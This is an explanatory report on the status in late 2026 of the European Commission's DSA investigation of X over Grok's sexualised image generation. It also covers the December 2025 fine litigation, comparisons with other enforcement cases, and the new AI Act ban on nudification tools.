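The Grok investigation was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. The Commission had announced no preliminary findings, interim measures, binding commitments or decision.

The European Commission's enforcement list, updated on 6 November, shows no step on Grok after the opening on 26 January. Preliminary findings and fines normally appear on the list with a press release, so it is fairly safe to conclude that there were none by 6 November. The list is less reliable on requests for information. It omits the one about Grok from September 2025, so X may have received others since January that are not public. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open.

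### What happens when the retention order expires

The retention order runs until the end of 2026, and no renewal had become public by 5 December. The Commission may have renewed it without announcing it, since its list leaves out even the original order. It also had more than three weeks left to issue a new one.

If the order lapses, the investigation continues, but the order will no longer stop X from deleting documents. For example, if a company's chat system normally erases messages after 30 days, turning that setting back on in January 2027 would erase nearly all the messages of 2026 at once, including those from the days when users were making the images.

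The timing would be awkward for the Commission because X will probably set out its full defence only after it receives preliminary findings, and officials may then want documents they had no reason to request earlier. For example, if X argued that a stricter filter would have blocked too many harmless pictures, officials would want to see the tests behind that claim.

The simplest solution is a new order that reaches X before 31 December. The Commission can explain why it needs the documents more easily than it could in January, because an investigation is now under way. It could also demand the most important documents by formal decision, or copy them during an inspection. Either would give it its own copies, but only of what it thought to ask for or managed to find.

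Even without any of these steps, the documents X has already handed over stay in the Commission's file, and X must keep the supporting documents for its risk assessments for at least three years.

Lawsuits in the United States may also require the companies to keep records, because parties to American lawsuits generally have to preserve relevant evidence. Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, reports that on 23 November the two states announced consumer-protection suits over Grok against X Corp., the former xAI companies and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which by then owned X Corp. But these suits are separate from the DSA case, and the Commission cannot enforce a duty owed to an American court.

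### The action plan and court cases about the December 2025 fine

Much of the later news about X and the DSA concerned the €120 million fine of December 2025, which was for X's checkmark, advertising archive and handling of researchers' requests for data. These developments were not progress on Grok, though they are easy to mistake for it.

On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's action plan for correcting those infringements. X has six months to carry out the plan, until mid-January 2027, and an independent auditor will check the results. The entry for this decision comes directly after the one on Grok in the Commission's list, which could mislead readers. The headline of BSS/AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) is also misleading, because none of the three infringements was about illegal content. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's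 Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a plan about transparency and access to data.

The plan does not end the court challenge to the fine. Besides the action by X.AI Holdings, the EU's General Court has two others before it, one brought by the Dublin company and X Holdings (T-114/26) and one by Musk (T-121/26). On 24 September the US government asked to intervene in both in support of annulling the decision.

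In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice mainly disputes whom the Commission can hold liable. It objects that the Commission reached American companies outside its jurisdiction. It also says the Commission's interpretation of "provider" ignores the corporate veil, the principle that shareholders are generally not liable for a company's debts and offences. In the department's view, the Commission wrongly drew in Musk as a private individual and his companies that had nothing to do with X.

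According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens. He said the Commission had a solid case and plenty of evidence, and left the outcome to the court.

Even if the court accepted the US argument, the Dublin company could remain liable because it is based in the EU and runs X there. The ruling could still affect a future Grok decision by settling which companies the Commission can address and whose turnover counts towards the maximum fine. SpaceX would find it hard to argue that it is unrelated to X now that it owns X Corp.

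### How the pace compares with other cases

By 6 November 2026 the Commission had fined three platforms under the DSA: X, AliExpress and Temu. The dates in the table come from the Commission's enforcement list, and the time since each case opened is rounded to whole months.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, first case | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 (7 months) | 5 December 2025 (24 months), €120 million |
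| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 (15 months) | 20 July 2026 (28 months), €550 million |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 (9 months) | 28 May 2026 (19 months), €200 million |
| X, Grok | 26 January 2026 | None after 10 months | None after 10 months |

After ten months, X's first case and Temu's had reached preliminary findings, but AliExpress's had not, so Grok's case is not unusually slow so far. A fine would come in August 2027 at Temu's pace or around June 2028 at AliExpress's, both well after the retention order expires.

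These estimates may be optimistic, because the table includes only cases that have ended in a fine and leaves out the slowest ones. The illegal-content part of X's first case is the closest match for the Grok case, since both involve the same platform and systemic risk. The Commission's list shows no preliminary findings on that part after almost three years.

The cases also differ in how much the Commission had to prove. X sold its checkmark openly, whereas the Grok charges depend heavily on what X did before it launched the features. AliExpress settled part of its case through binding commitments on the day it received preliminary findings, which left less to decide. The Commission had been asking X about Grok since September 2025, so the opening date only roughly indicates when the work started.

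Some cases end without a fine. On 3 December the Commission secured binding commitments from Meta to simplify its tools for reporting illegal content and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

### What the next stage looks like

On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They are a useful guide to what X may face, because they also concern the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission had opened that case 31 months earlier, in April 2024.

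The European Commission criticised Meta's assessment of the risk and found its countermeasures weak. It said Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts created to post scam advertisements in bulk, and had given users poor tools for reporting them. Meta had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual risk reports, but it seemed not to have learned from experience.

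The Commission could not make quite the same argument about Grok, because X's published reports do not mention it. The Commission would have to show that X overlooked a risk it should have seen, rather than that X recognised a risk and did too little. If X's staff wrote internal warnings and X kept them, they could help show that X did recognise the risk, which would make the two cases more alike.

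The evidence against Meta included public material from outside the company, Meta's replies to requests for information, and complaints forwarded by the Irish, Czech and Austrian Digital Services Coordinators. The Commission did not mention a retention order, so it can evidently build a risk-assessment case without one, at least where the company has written about the risk in its reports.

The Commission can also use preliminary findings to suggest what a platform should change. It suggested that Meta verify advertisers, train its human reviewers better and exchange scam warnings with banks. For Grok, it could propose testing each new image feature before release, or reliably blocking sexualised edits of real people. Such proposals are not yet orders, because the company can reply before the Commission decides.

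### Whether the Commission has been too slow

Vergnolle sees the case as a test of whether the DSA works at all. If regulators cannot meaningfully enforce it against child sexual abuse material, the most clearly illegal content, she asks what they can do about more contested harms such as disinformation and addictive design. She also points to US government pressure to scale back enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* similarly argues that the investigation must produce results for the DSA to fulfil its potential.

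The criticism is strongest where it concerns the victims, because a fine in 2028 would do little for someone whose altered photograph spread in January 2026. But the charges concern X's precautions, so the illegality of the images does not settle them. Vergnolle also describes at least 23,000 of the images as child sexual abuse material, a stronger claim than the Center for Countering Digital Hate made in its estimate.

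The Commission does not seem to have publicly defended the length of the Grok investigation. It could argue that it needs sound evidence and must respect X's right to reply. X and Musk are already challenging the first fine in court, and the US government is seeking to join them, so a rushed decision on Grok would be easy to challenge.

X's right to reply explains only part of the time, though. X can reply formally only after it receives preliminary findings, and in the three completed cases the fine came 10 to 17 months after the findings. The Commission has spent the ten months so far gathering and analysing evidence. X's rights are a weaker justification for a long wait at this stage, although internal records from a large company can take months to obtain and read.

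The Commission has moved much faster when it could threaten interim measures. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case over the TikTok Lite app and announced that it intended to impose them. TikTok suspended the disputed features within two days, and the Commission accepted binding commitments on 5 August, 15 weeks after opening the case. With Grok, X had already restricted image editing before the investigation opened, so the same threat could have achieved less. If the Commission had evidence that the restrictions on X were failing, its decision not to use interim measures would be much harder to defend than the lack of a fine.

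### The ban on nudification tools

A new prohibition in the AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual or intimate content, including "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Companies cannot sell or offer such systems in the EU, and nobody can use them there, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

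The ban covers tools built for this purpose. As provisionally agreed in May, it also covers systems placed on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This second category matters for general image generators like Grok, because their makers can say they built them for other uses. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

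The ban fills several gaps in the DSA:

- It reaches stand-alone apps and websites, including Grok's own, whereas the DSA case concerns Grok inside X.
- It applies to the tool that makes the images. The DSA mainly addresses how such content spreads on platforms, as AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* points out.
- Missing safeguards can themselves breach the ban, so an authority does not have to prove that a company neglected a risk assessment.
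- The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 6% under the DSA.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court. The ban does not cover what Grok did in January 2026, because it only began to apply eleven months later. It could apply to Grok from now on if the current safeguards are inadequate. The standard for adequate safeguards is still partly unsettled, because the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

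On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also sent requests for information under the DSA about nudification apps to Meta, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Google Play. It did not send one to X, but the requests concerned how people find and download such apps, so the omission is weak evidence about the Grok case.

### New rules or firmer enforcement

Vergnolle questions whether adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. She argues that the company chose to remove Grok's safeguards or not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. On this view, the DSA already required X to deal with the danger, and another law does not make up for weak enforcement of the DSA.

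Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the ban, told Euronews (2026) there was a perceived gap in the law on deepfakes. Kitson quotes him as saying that victims had been left to seek a remedy after finding an image, and that the EU was now "stopping it at source". AlgorithmWatch's Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) also supported a ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, but wanted lawmakers to design it so it would not catch legitimate uses.

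Vergnolle has the better argument about Grok inside X, where the Commission already had the power to act. McNamara's is stronger for stand-alone nudification sites, most of which are not platforms under the DSA. Firmer enforcement of the DSA would have done little about those sites except make them harder to find through app stores, search engines and social networks.

The new ban needs enforcement too. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online, according to research that Green MEPs commissioned from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide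 in October, over six million of them from the EU.

Most of the operators had not withdrawn voluntarily by the first afternoon, although negotiators had agreed on the ban in May. A count taken that early cannot show whether the ban will work. Authorities will have to pursue the operators that remain, and some of those authorities are very new. The AI Office responsible for enforcement in Ireland, where X has its EU base, was only five months old.
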